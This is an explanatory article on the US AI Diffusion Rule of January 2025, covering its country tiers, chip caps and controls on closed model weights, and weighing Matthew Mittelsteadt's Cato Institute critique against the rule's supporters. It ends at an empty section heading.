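# Matthew Mittelsteadt on the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule

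## What the AI Diffusion Rule required, and who Mittelsteadt is

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a US regulation of January 2025 that placed exports of advanced AI chips and the most powerful closed AI models under a worldwide licensing system. The Biden administration issued it in its last days to limit adversaries' access to the inputs for advanced AI. According to the lawyer Cooper (2025), in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it was also meant to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. Matthew Mittelsteadt, then a technology policy research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposed the rule. In a comment to the government, posted online as the Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Bureau of Industry and Security Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he argued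 that American leadership in AI depends on spreading American models around the world. The Trump administration moved to withdraw the rule in May 2025.

### Export controls before 2025

An export control is a legal limit on which goods, software or technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which set these limits for most American commercial products. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user, as Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* explains. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of approval and others under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. A license exception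 lets an export go ahead without an individual license if the parties meet set conditions. The regulations also cover shipments from one foreign country to another and some foreign-made products made with US technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, when it began to require a license for sending the chips, and certain equipment for making them, to China. The purpose, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to more countries of concern. It also began to require a license for shipments anywhere in the world if the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS added a streamlined process for pre-approved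 data centers in October 2024 and new limits on high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, in December. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule and a related regulation on due diligence in the chip trade, both described in the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule applied to large quantities of chips going almost anywhere, whereas earlier controls had mostly applied to a limited set of countries where BIS thought even a few chips dangerous.

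### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January 2025. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It formally took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and data centers had until 15 January 2026 to meet certain security conditions.

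The rule required a license or an exception to export advanced AI chips to any country. How easily a buyer could get one depended on which of three groups the buyer's country was in. Commentators called these groups tiers, although the regulation does not use that term.

Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose the 18 because their governments had taken measures against the diversion of technology, and because it expected firms there to use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. Companies in these countries could generally go on buying chips without a license, but they had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to outsiders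 or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models. Location alone did not qualify a buyer, so a company in Germany with a parent company in Brazil fell outside the exception.

Tier 3 covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Little changed for them, since BIS kept its existing strict rules and its presumption of denial.

All other countries were in Tier 2. Reason puts the number at roughly 150, including India and Brazil. Poland was also in Tier 2, although it belongs to both NATO and the European Union.

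### The chip limits for Tier 2

BIS expressed the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The rule doesn't convert the limits into numbers of chips. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training at the time, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 TPP. The right-hand column below divides the limits by that figure to estimate the equivalent number of H100s.

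| Route for a Tier 2 destination | Limit | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country, in total for 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses after assurances between governments | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | about 100,000 |
| Approved operator, national status | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
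| Approved operator, universal status | 25% of the company's AI computing power outside Tier 1 and the United States, and 7% in any one such country | varies by company |

Ordinary licenses were the default. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. Chips that failed or left the country no longer counted, so the cap limited the stock of chips in a country rather than its total purchases. A Tier 2 government could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent if it assured the US government that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests.

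A data-center operator could avoid the national cap by becoming a validated end user, which meant that BIS had vetted its security, ownership and ties to foreign militaries and intelligence services. Companies headquartered in the United States or Tier 1 could apply for universal status, a single authorization to build data centers in any country outside Tier 3. The percentages in the table limited how much of their computing power they could place abroad, and American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Tier 2 companies could apply only for national status, which required a separate authorization for each country. BIS set the limits for national status by estimating how large a cluster of chips the most advanced models would need, then allowing clusters about 12 months behind that. The rule is inconsistent about whether national status also required an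 arrangement between the two governments. One provision makes it a condition, while another only allows Washington to seek assurances first.

The rule barred even operators with validated status from training the most powerful closed models in Tier 2 countries without permission from BIS. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the operative text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

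The small-order exception let buyers who needed far fewer chips than frontier training takes get them without a license. The buyer had to receive the chips directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within its annual limit. BIS did not count these orders toward the national cap, which covered only licensed chips.

### The control on model weights

Chips drew most of the attention. Mittelsteadt complained in the Cato Institute's *Trump Administration Reportedly Targeting Key AI Export Regulation* that many people overlooked the other half of the rule, which concerned model weights. These are the numbers that make up an AI model, learned during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, and a copy can cross a border in moments.

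The new control applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). BIS used computation as a stand-in for capability. Its technical notes explain how to count operations in a simple case. For a basic network with N parameters, or weights, each item of training data takes about 6N operations: 2N to produce an output and 4N to work out the corrections. Training on D items therefore takes about 6ND operations, so a model with one trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion items, which for a language model are words or pieces of words. Later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counts toward the total. The training of another closed model can also count, if that model generated the data used in more than a tenth of the training operations. In the months before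 the compliance date, Mittelsteadt told Reason that every model existing at the time was under the threshold.

The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, regardless of size. A developer could also train an open model further and keep the result private without a license, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to reach the best open model's level of capability, whichever was higher.

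Under another exemption, BIS did not control a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. The release of a stronger open model could therefore raise the threshold and lift the control from closed models that had been above it. The rule also covered closed weights above the threshold that developers had trained outside the United States on chips subject to US controls.

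The restrictions on exporting controlled weights depended mostly on the nationality of the company receiving them. A license exception allowed exports to companies headquartered in the United States or Tier 1, and those companies could hold the weights in any country outside Tier 3. If the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent was anywhere else, the exporter needed a license, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

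The license exception came with security conditions. A facility holding controlled weights had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that handle highly sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a 24-hour roving guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used and monitor how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, that connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface. Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting, which ruled out people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier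 3 country.

These controls covered where weights were held and who held them. Most people who use a closed model never hold its weights. They send requests over the internet to the provider's servers, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on this kind of access. The conditions for approved data centers repeat this and add that a ban on API access could follow only if the US government placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

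### One model, three hosts

Suppose an American developer has a closed model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and outperforms every open-weight model. The developer wants to keep copies of the weights in Europe so that customers there get quicker responses.

A developer that sends model weights to a British company's data center in London needs no individual license, because Britain is in Tier 1 and the license exception applies. The exception for weights still requires the data center to meet the security conditions, even though Britain is an ally.

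Next the developer wants a copy in Warsaw, where the same British company runs another data center. Poland is in Tier 2, but the exception still applies because the company has its headquarters in Britain and Poland is not in Tier 3. The developer again needs no license, as long as the Warsaw site meets the same security conditions as the London one.

If a Polish company instead offered to host the model in a data center it owned and ran, perhaps on the same street in Warsaw and with equally good security, the exception would not apply. The developer would have to apply for a license, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. Building the site in London would not help the Polish company, because its parent would still be in Poland. Validated status could bring the company tens of thousands of chips, but its conditions did not allow an operator to keep controlled weights in a Tier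 2 facility that a Tier 2 company both owned and ran.

Polish customers could use the model in all three cases. Even if the Polish host never received the weights, customers could send requests to the server in London or to one in the United States.

### Mittelsteadt's career

Mittelsteadt has degrees in economics and Russian studies, public administration and cybersecurity, and has worked in healthcare IT. Before joining the Cato Institute, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where he worked on the design of AI regulation, critical infrastructure and the supply of AI talent, according to the center's *Matt Mittelsteadt*. He also co-founded its AI and Progress Project and has written a newsletter on AI policy, *Digital Spirits*. The Cato Institute's *Matt Mittelsteadt* lists his subjects there as cybersecurity, the adoption of new technology, and market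 access and international trade. He was a Cato fellow when he criticized the rule, on which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67 public comments. He has since moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank, where he is a senior researcher on the Frontier Security team, according to IAPS's *Matthew Mittelsteadt*. The team studies the security problems that the most powerful AI systems create. Its published work includes research on AI agents capable of cyber operations and on how to give defenders an advantage in access to such models, according to IAPS's *Introducing The Attack Surface*.

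## Mittelsteadt's case against the rule

Mittelsteadt warned about export controls before the rule appeared. On 8 November 2024, three days after the presidential election, he published a post on Digital Spirits titled "Trump's AI Choice: Compete or Control?", whose subtitle called excessive tariffs and export controls a critical risk to America's edge in AI. He set out his case against the rule itself in a May 2025 comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The comment is mainly about model weights. He discussed chips, and training computation as a measure of risk, in a short interview with Reason.

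Mittelsteadt argues in the comment that American companies stay ahead in AI because people worldwide use their models. A license requirement for model weights would make those models more expensive to host abroad and keep them out of many foreign companies' data centers. Customers would then switch to foreign models, taking their money and data with them. How much of this would have happened depends largely on what customers lose by using a model over the internet instead of holding a copy.

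### Data and revenue from abroad

In the text that the Cato Institute published, Mittelsteadt argues that worldwide use of an AI model helps its developer build the next one. He says developers learn from how people use their models, so limiting where a model can go also limits training data. He adds that they need foreign revenue to pay for research. He writes that investors had pledged $1 trillion for AI over four years, about 3 percent of the US economy, and that barriers abroad could stop them from earning it back.

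The $1 trillion figure is less reliable than it looks. Mittelsteadt takes it from his own *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*, a March 2025 submission to the White House about tariffs and ideological bias. That document cites a Bloomberg article whose headline is about technology companies' pledges to invest in the United States, without limiting them to AI. The 3 percent figure also compares four years of investment with one year of national output, so the yearly share is below 1 percent. Still, a company that spends heavily on training needs many paying customers, whatever the exact total.

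He made much the same argument about chips to Reason, saying that companies that lose foreign markets earn less, invest less in research and eventually fall behind. This assumes that the chips kept out of those markets would go unsold. If Nvidia could sell the same chips to a buyer in Virginia or Tokyo, a cap on Brazil would leave its revenue roughly unchanged.

The argument from data and revenue doesn't by itself count against a control on weights, because the rule didn't restrict API access. A developer that serves customers through an API collects the payment and, if its terms allow, keeps a record of their queries. If another company hosts the weights, the developer may have to share the revenue and may never see the data. Mittelsteadt therefore also has to show that some foreign customers need the weights hosted nearby or need to hold the weights themselves.

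### A license that keeps changing

Mittelsteadt thought that even a modest license for weights would lead to constant revision, so companies would have to plan around the next version of the rule as well as the current one. His example was the $5.5 billion that Nvidia lost on the H20, a chip it sold in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale (Phenomenal World, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later persuaded the president to drop the ban.

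The H20 shows that a company can follow an export control carefully and still lose billions when the government changes it. It is weaker evidence about model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule did not cause the loss, and the chip was bound for China. Washington had been restricting exports to China for years, whereas the new license for weights would have affected mostly friendly and neutral countries.

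The rule did provide for revision. Under AGORA's copy of the text, BIS would review the national chip caps every year. The threshold for controlling model weights would rise as developers published better open models, and a company could ask BIS to confirm that its model was no longer controlled. The threshold's automatic adjustment favored exporters. BIS would have had to issue a new regulation to tighten the control.

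Mittelsteadt also pointed to the rule's warning about open-weight models, which BIS had left uncontrolled. If BIS later acted on that warning, the license requirement could extend to models that anyone can now download. The conditions for approved data centers exempt the intentional publication of weights, data or code, but BIS could have easily removed that exemption.

His enforcement objection concerns BIS's discretion and the capacity to audit hosts. The rule's text supports him on discretion, at least for companies from Tier 2. As data-center operators, they could apply only for national status, for which the rule set no decision deadline and BIS could impose further requirements depending on the risks it saw in the location. For universal status, BIS was to decide applications within 30 days "as appropriate" and could add no conditions beyond the published list.

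### The "diffusion tax"

Mittelsteadt called the cost of the hosting conditions a "diffusion tax", which would fall on hosts in allied countries too. He listed guards, dedicated servers and audits costing up to $367,000 a year, and argued that there were too few accredited assessors to carry out the audits.

The $367,000 figure comes from *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It covers FedRAMP, the program through which US agencies approve cloud services for their own use. GAO sent questionnaires to 13 cloud providers and got cost estimates from eight. One put its cost at about $367,000, counting only what it paid its outside assessor while seeking authorization. GAO does not present that as an annual fee or a maximum, and its sample was too small to generalize from.

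The comparison is reasonable because the rule borrowed this program's standard, but the figure probably overstates the cost of the yearly audit and understates the cost of preparing for the first one. The eight providers' estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million, an average of roughly $1.5 million. A small business that included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes reported $3 million. Several providers told GAO that they had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them to meet federal requirements. Foreign data centers would often have been in the same position.

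They would have avoided some of the expense. Four providers said it was hard to find a federal agency willing to sponsor their authorization, but the rule required only a yearly attestation from an accredited assessor, with no mention of a sponsor. Guards were also optional.

Whether these sums would deter anyone depends on who pays them. An H100 chip running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $56 million, and real training runs cost more because chips rarely reach full speed. A developer that has spent this much can easily afford an assessor in Frankfurt, but a regional hosting company with few customers might not be able to, especially since it would also need dedicated servers.

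The evidence for a shortage of assessors is thinner. Three providers complained to GAO about assessors, but mostly for interpreting the requirements inconsistently, and GAO did not measure whether there were enough assessors. The rule would have narrowed the choice by accepting only assessors who had already completed a certification at FedRAMP's highest security level. Only 17 percent of the authorizations major agencies were using in April 2023 were at that level. A shortage was therefore plausible, especially if data centers in dozens of countries had applied at once.

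### Which models were over the threshold

In the spring of 2025 Mittelsteadt maintained that no existing model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. His comment cites as evidence an article about open models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI. But BIS had exempted open models, so even if the article showed that all of them were below the threshold, it would not be evidence about the models BIS planned to control.

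His claim was doubtful even then. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so he could not have known that every closed model was below the threshold. On 30 May 2025 Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would be above it by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Some had apparently crossed it by September 2025, according to the background note to a RAND Forecasting Initiative question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI estimated at the time that the largest was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI.

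Nobody outside the companies has an exact count of models above 10^26 for late 2026. BIS would have controlled only some of them, because of the exemption tied to the best open model.

If Mittelsteadt was wrong about the threshold, his wider case becomes stronger, because the license would raise the cost of hosting the leading models as soon as it took effect, instead of being a nuisance only for future models.

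Mittelsteadt had a separate objection to the threshold. He told Reason that a large amount of training does not in itself make a model intelligent or dangerous. This is true, and BIS partly allowed for it by using benchmarks to compare closed models with open ones. But this comparison could only exempt large models that turned out to be unremarkable, so the rule would still miss a small model that was unexpectedly capable.

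### What API access leaves out

Mittelsteadt argued that scarcity abroad would shift market share to foreign companies and weaken the cyber defenses of American allies. He singled out Poland, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were also in Tier 2. Only 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, were in the favored group.

Polish customers could still have used American models through an API or through a copy that an eligible company held in Warsaw. The table shows which uses these two routes would have covered.

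| Use in a Tier 2 country | API access to a server abroad | Local data center run by a US or Tier 1 company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office work, coding and research | Yes | Yes |
| Work on data that must stay in the country | No | Yes |
| Work that must stay on systems a local company or government owns | No | No |
| Work without a reliable connection | No | No |

Distance is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, because signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. A round trip between Warsaw and London, about 1,450 kilometers apart, takes at least 15 milliseconds, and one between Warsaw and northern Virginia takes at least 72. Real routes are longer, but a person waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice the delay. It matters more for a machine that has to react at once, or for a service that sends a model hundreds of short requests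 in a row. Running a copy of the model locally would solve this, but an eligible company might not find it worthwhile to build a data center in a small country.

Cyber defense shows both the strength and the limits of his argument. In a 2025 essay for the Cato Institute about proposals to ban Chinese AI, he wrote that each model has its own strengths and will find different weaknesses in software, so defenders should scan their code with several. He was writing about American defenders using foreign models, but the same reasoning applies to a Polish bank that wants to use an American one. The bank could send most of its code through an API. A defense ministry would be much less willing to send a classified network's code to a foreign company's server, and if it asked for the model's weights, BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

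Access to an API can also be cut off from abroad, while a local copy of the weights would keep working. The Spectator's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for non-US persons. A government that depends on a model for its defenses has good reason to worry about losing access, even if it rarely needs a local copy under normal conditions.

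The argument about scarcity therefore does not apply to most commercial customers, who can use an API and who provide most of the revenue and data. API access does not serve a smaller group of users, including armed forces and operators of isolated networks, so Mittelsteadt's point about allied security is stronger than his point about market share.

### Resentment among allies

Mittelsteadt also expected countries to resent unequal access and turn toward Chinese models. The rule's ranking awkwardly split the European Union, which is supposed to be a single market, into 10 countries in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2.

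The rule treated model weights more harshly than chips. Security assurances could double a Tier 2 country's chip cap, but the text in AGORA includes no similar benefit for weights. A government could therefore do everything Washington asked on chips and its companies could still be refused the best models.

However, a resentful buyer would not necessarily choose a Chinese model. A Polish host that could not get the most powerful closed model could still run an American model below the threshold, or any open model. A Chinese model had to be better or cheaper than all of these alternatives, or at least good enough for a buyer who no longer wanted to depend on Washington.

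### Cars, ships and laptops

The comment's last major objection is that BIS wrote the hosting conditions for data centers, which shut out every other place a model might run, such as vehicles, ships and local devices. A car cannot meet those security conditions, so even a British carmaker would have needed an individual license to install a controlled model in its cars. BIS would not have presumed denial, however, because the company would have been from a Tier 1 country.

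In 2025 this was mostly a problem for the future. A model with one trillion 16-bit parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. Quantization, which stores each number less precisely, can reduce that to 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, but this is still far more memory than a laptop or a car's computer has. Ships are the best of his three examples because they could carry a suitable server.

Quantizing a controlled foreign-made model to shrink it would not have freed it from the rule. Developers often train small models on the answers of a larger one, which could also have brought the small models under the license, because the larger model's training could count toward the threshold. As small models improve, more of them might have been caught this way. BIS could have fixed the problem and kept the license by adding a separate exception for devices that encrypt their weights.

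### Rules for specific contexts

Mittelsteadt explained his alternative most clearly in his essay for the Cato Institute, a response to two proposals from early 2025. OpenAI had asked the government to ban Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks, and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to ban all AI developed in China. Mittelsteadt accepted that Chinese models deserved suspicion, since the Chinese government can demand companies' data. But he thought a general ban would deprive Americans of competition and of techniques they could learn from.

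He proposed openness by default, writing that "rules should be the exception." Ordinary users would choose which models to trust, and app stores would remove software with clear security problems. The government would step in only in settings where the risk was unacceptable. He modeled this on the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a bill that would keep the Chinese company's software off federal systems and leave everyone else free to use it.

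The essay is about foreign models entering the United States, and only part of its approach applies to American models being exported. Openness by default would shift the burden of proof from the Polish hosting company to BIS, which would have to find something wrong with the company, such as an owner with ties to the Chinese military, before it could refuse a license. This would remove the oddest results of a test based on nationality, and the United States already screens foreign buyers this way for many other products.

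Informed users and app stores help less with exports. Someone who installs an untrustworthy app mainly risks their own data and can delete the app later, but a host that fails to protect an American model's weights puts other people at risk, and nobody can recall stolen copies. A narrower export rule would therefore have to identify dangerous recipients before the weights left the country.

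## The case for the rule and where the two sides disagree

The rule's supporters thought the United States could not keep advanced chips from China by controlling only exports to China. They wrote much less about model weights, the subject of most of Mittelsteadt's comment, so the two sides often did not address each other's arguments. IAPS, the think tank he later joined, was among the supporters.

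### Why supporters wanted a worldwide rule

*Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025) is a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare that discussed the rule in the week it came out. Heim, an AI researcher at the think tank RAND, explained that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, often called compute. Of these, only compute comes from a physical product that a government can stop at a border. Controls on China alone left gaps, because a buyer in a neighboring country could import chips and pass them on. A Chinese company could also use the internet to rent chips located abroad.

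The rental market was already large. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported a projection that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, would lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia by 2027, about 18 percent of the country's projected total. Heim admitted that the rule barely regulated remote access itself, but a cap on Malaysia's chips would have left less capacity for Chinese companies to rent.

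The think tank IAPS called stolen model weights a "compute shortcut" in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it, and needs chips only to run the model. Heim thought hackers were a more likely threat than someone walking out of a data center with a hard drive. He also pointed out a large gap in export controls, which don't apply inside the United States, where companies train and run most of the leading models. As far as he knew, no rule required companies to give weights stored there the protection that a copy in London would have needed.

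Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also worried about where companies would build data centers. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it wrote that some foreign governments were offering money and energy on a huge scale to attract them. Chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build everywhere at once, so Anthropic expected that building more data centers abroad would mean building fewer in the United States. It compared this with chip manufacturing, where the US share of world production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Anthropic stood to gain from caps on foreign buyers, which would have left more computing power for American companies that need large amounts of it, as Anthropic does. But it also develops closed models, which made it one of the companies Mittelsteadt wanted to spare from a weights license, and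 it still accepted the idea in principle, asking for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights."

Heim and Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also defended the rule as more predictable than the earlier system. Since October 2023, buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a license for every shipment, and Washington negotiated the conditions in private, as it did for a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The new rule published its conditions. This fairly answers Mittelsteadt's complaint about uncertainty for Gulf buyers, but not for model weights, which had not needed such a license before.

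All three organizations that filed comments in support wanted changes. Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule in force while amending it, because Chinese companies were stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline. It proposed letting Tier 2 countries obtain more chips if they signed agreements against smuggling. High-risk countries would have to sign such agreements before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Anthropic also wanted a lower limit on the size of orders allowed without a license, and more money for BIS enforcement. IAPS hoped for a "strong, streamlined successor" that would limit imports by any country, including allies, that failed to uphold US controls. It also recommended technology that can verify a chip's location.

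The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, wanted BIS to set out what a country had to do to earn better access. Its proposed criteria included screening foreign investment, matching US export controls and protecting university research. It also wanted the security standards for data centers to cover contractors' systems and nearby infrastructure, which Chinese hackers had targeted.

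### Training compute as a sign of risk

Many supporters of compute thresholds agree with Mittelsteadt's point to Reason that a lot of training does not in itself make a model risky, but they still want thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim has also worked, calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because regulators can measure training compute early in a model's development and outsiders can verify the figure.

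The AI Diffusion Rule used its threshold for more than that. Once a model was controlled, a Polish company faced the presumption of denial even if nobody had tested whether the model was dangerous. Mittelsteadt's objection is therefore stronger against this rule than against thresholds in general. The AI company Cohere had made a similar complaint in *The Limits of Thresholds*, warning that regulators could focus on models above a threshold even if they were no riskier than models below it.

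Thresholds also go out of date. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Heim wrote that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months over 12 years. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 3.5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after two. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models, and the rule's threshold could adjust automatically only upward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also raised algorithmic progress in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) and questioned the focus on pre-training, the long first stage of training. Some newer models improve by using more compute while they work out an answer, and a count of training operations leaves that out.

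Testing models above and below the threshold of 10^26 operations for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, would settle whether the threshold is a good filter. If models below it regularly did as well as those above it, it would be a poor one. Supporters could not offer such test results in January 2025. Heim believed that no public model had crossed the threshold, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that no existing model had. Mittelsteadt later made the same claim, which was at least a common view at the time of the rule.

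### What DeepSeek showed

In his comment, published by the Cato Institute, Mittelsteadt mentioned the "DeepSeek moment" only as a sign that America's lead was insecure. The argument that export controls had backfired came from other critics, notably John Villasenor, a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for about $5.6 million. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), Villasenor argued that a shortage of chips had pushed DeepSeek's engineers to find more efficient methods. He expected China to eventually make its own leading chips and then have both the chips and the better methods. He added that smuggling and remote access had already weakened the controls.

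DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that the October 2022 controls applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia therefore lowered only the interconnect speed, on one model by blowing tiny fuses built into finished chips. US officials had expected a new chip for China to take years. They understood their mistake by December 2022 but did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, not all of it for AI chips.

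The $5.6 million figure also covers only the final training run, about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

RAND and CSIS both replied that AI companies everywhere had been pursuing efficiency anyway. Lin and Heim added that if less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would be leading the field. This is a good argument against the idea that scarcity is itself an advantage, but it doesn't address Villasenor's warning about what happens when the scarcity ends.

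The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Liang had an interest in getting the bans lifted, but he would have had little reason to complain if they had helped him.

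One statistic in the supporters' case is weaker evidence than it appears, because the slowdown it shows in Chinese labs' computing growth began before the first US controls on AI chips in October 2022. Anthropic cited an Epoch AI analysis in which American labs had increased their training compute fivefold each year since late 2021, while Chinese labs had increased theirs threefold.

DeepSeek's success shows that BIS designed the 2022 limits badly. It is poor evidence about the AI Diffusion Rule, because the rule would not have stopped a purchase that was legal in 2023. A better test would be whether Chinese developers fall further behind as the chips they bought before October 2023 age, or keep up by using smuggled, rented and domestic chips.

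### Lost sales and smuggled chips

Mittelsteadt's argument about lost foreign markets was brief, but Villasenor had made a similar one in detail in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). Villasenor expected each company with universal status to put 7 percent of its computing power in each of three large markets, which would use up most of the 25 percent it could place in Tier 2 and leave very little for many smaller countries. He expected prices to rise and excluded countries to look for suppliers outside the United States.

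The 25 percent limit was close to what the industry was already doing. According to SemiAnalysis data in Harithas's paper, more than 75 percent of AI data-center capacity was in the United States and Tier 1. The rule would mainly have restricted growth. Malaysia was on course to expand its data-center capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably have broken the 7 percent limit. In India, the conglomerate Reliance had announced a data center costing $20 billion to $30 billion, while the 50,000 H100 chips in a country's basic allocation would have cost about $1.25 billion.

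If the rule blocked a sale, however, Nvidia might have sold the chips to another customer. CSIS describes the company as limited by supply, with many customers waiting for every chip its manufacturer could produce. Larry Ellison, Oracle's cofounder, recounted a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take more of their money. A blocked order would have been a much bigger problem for a Malaysian developer with a half-built data center than for Nvidia.

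Estimates of how many chips reached China illegally vary widely. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. CNAS, which published the paper with IAPS, gave the median as about 140,000. Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made. Few of these allegations have been proven in court, and the true number could be higher or lower.

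Some of the smuggling cases are less relevant than supporters suggested. Anthropic cited an operation that moved 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million through a South Korean company. That is about $226 a chip, while an H100 costs over $23,000 by Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic also cited processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump, but those were ordinary Intel processors, not AI chips. More serious evidence came from the news outlet The Information, whose reporters interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks. According to CSIS, each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

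The rule might also have stopped less smuggling than its supporters hoped. The small-order exception allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s a year, so 83 shell companies could have bought 140,000 without needing a license or counting toward a national cap. The companies would have had to make false declarations, but smugglers already do that. Anthropic's request to lower the limit addressed this weakness.

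A proper comparison of the rule's costs and benefits requires knowing how many smuggled chips had passed through Tier 2 countries in orders large enough for the rule to block, and how many chips Nvidia could not have sold elsewhere. Because chips were in such short supply in 2025, the immediate loss of sales was probably small, but it would grow if production caught up with demand.

### Allies and gradual drift

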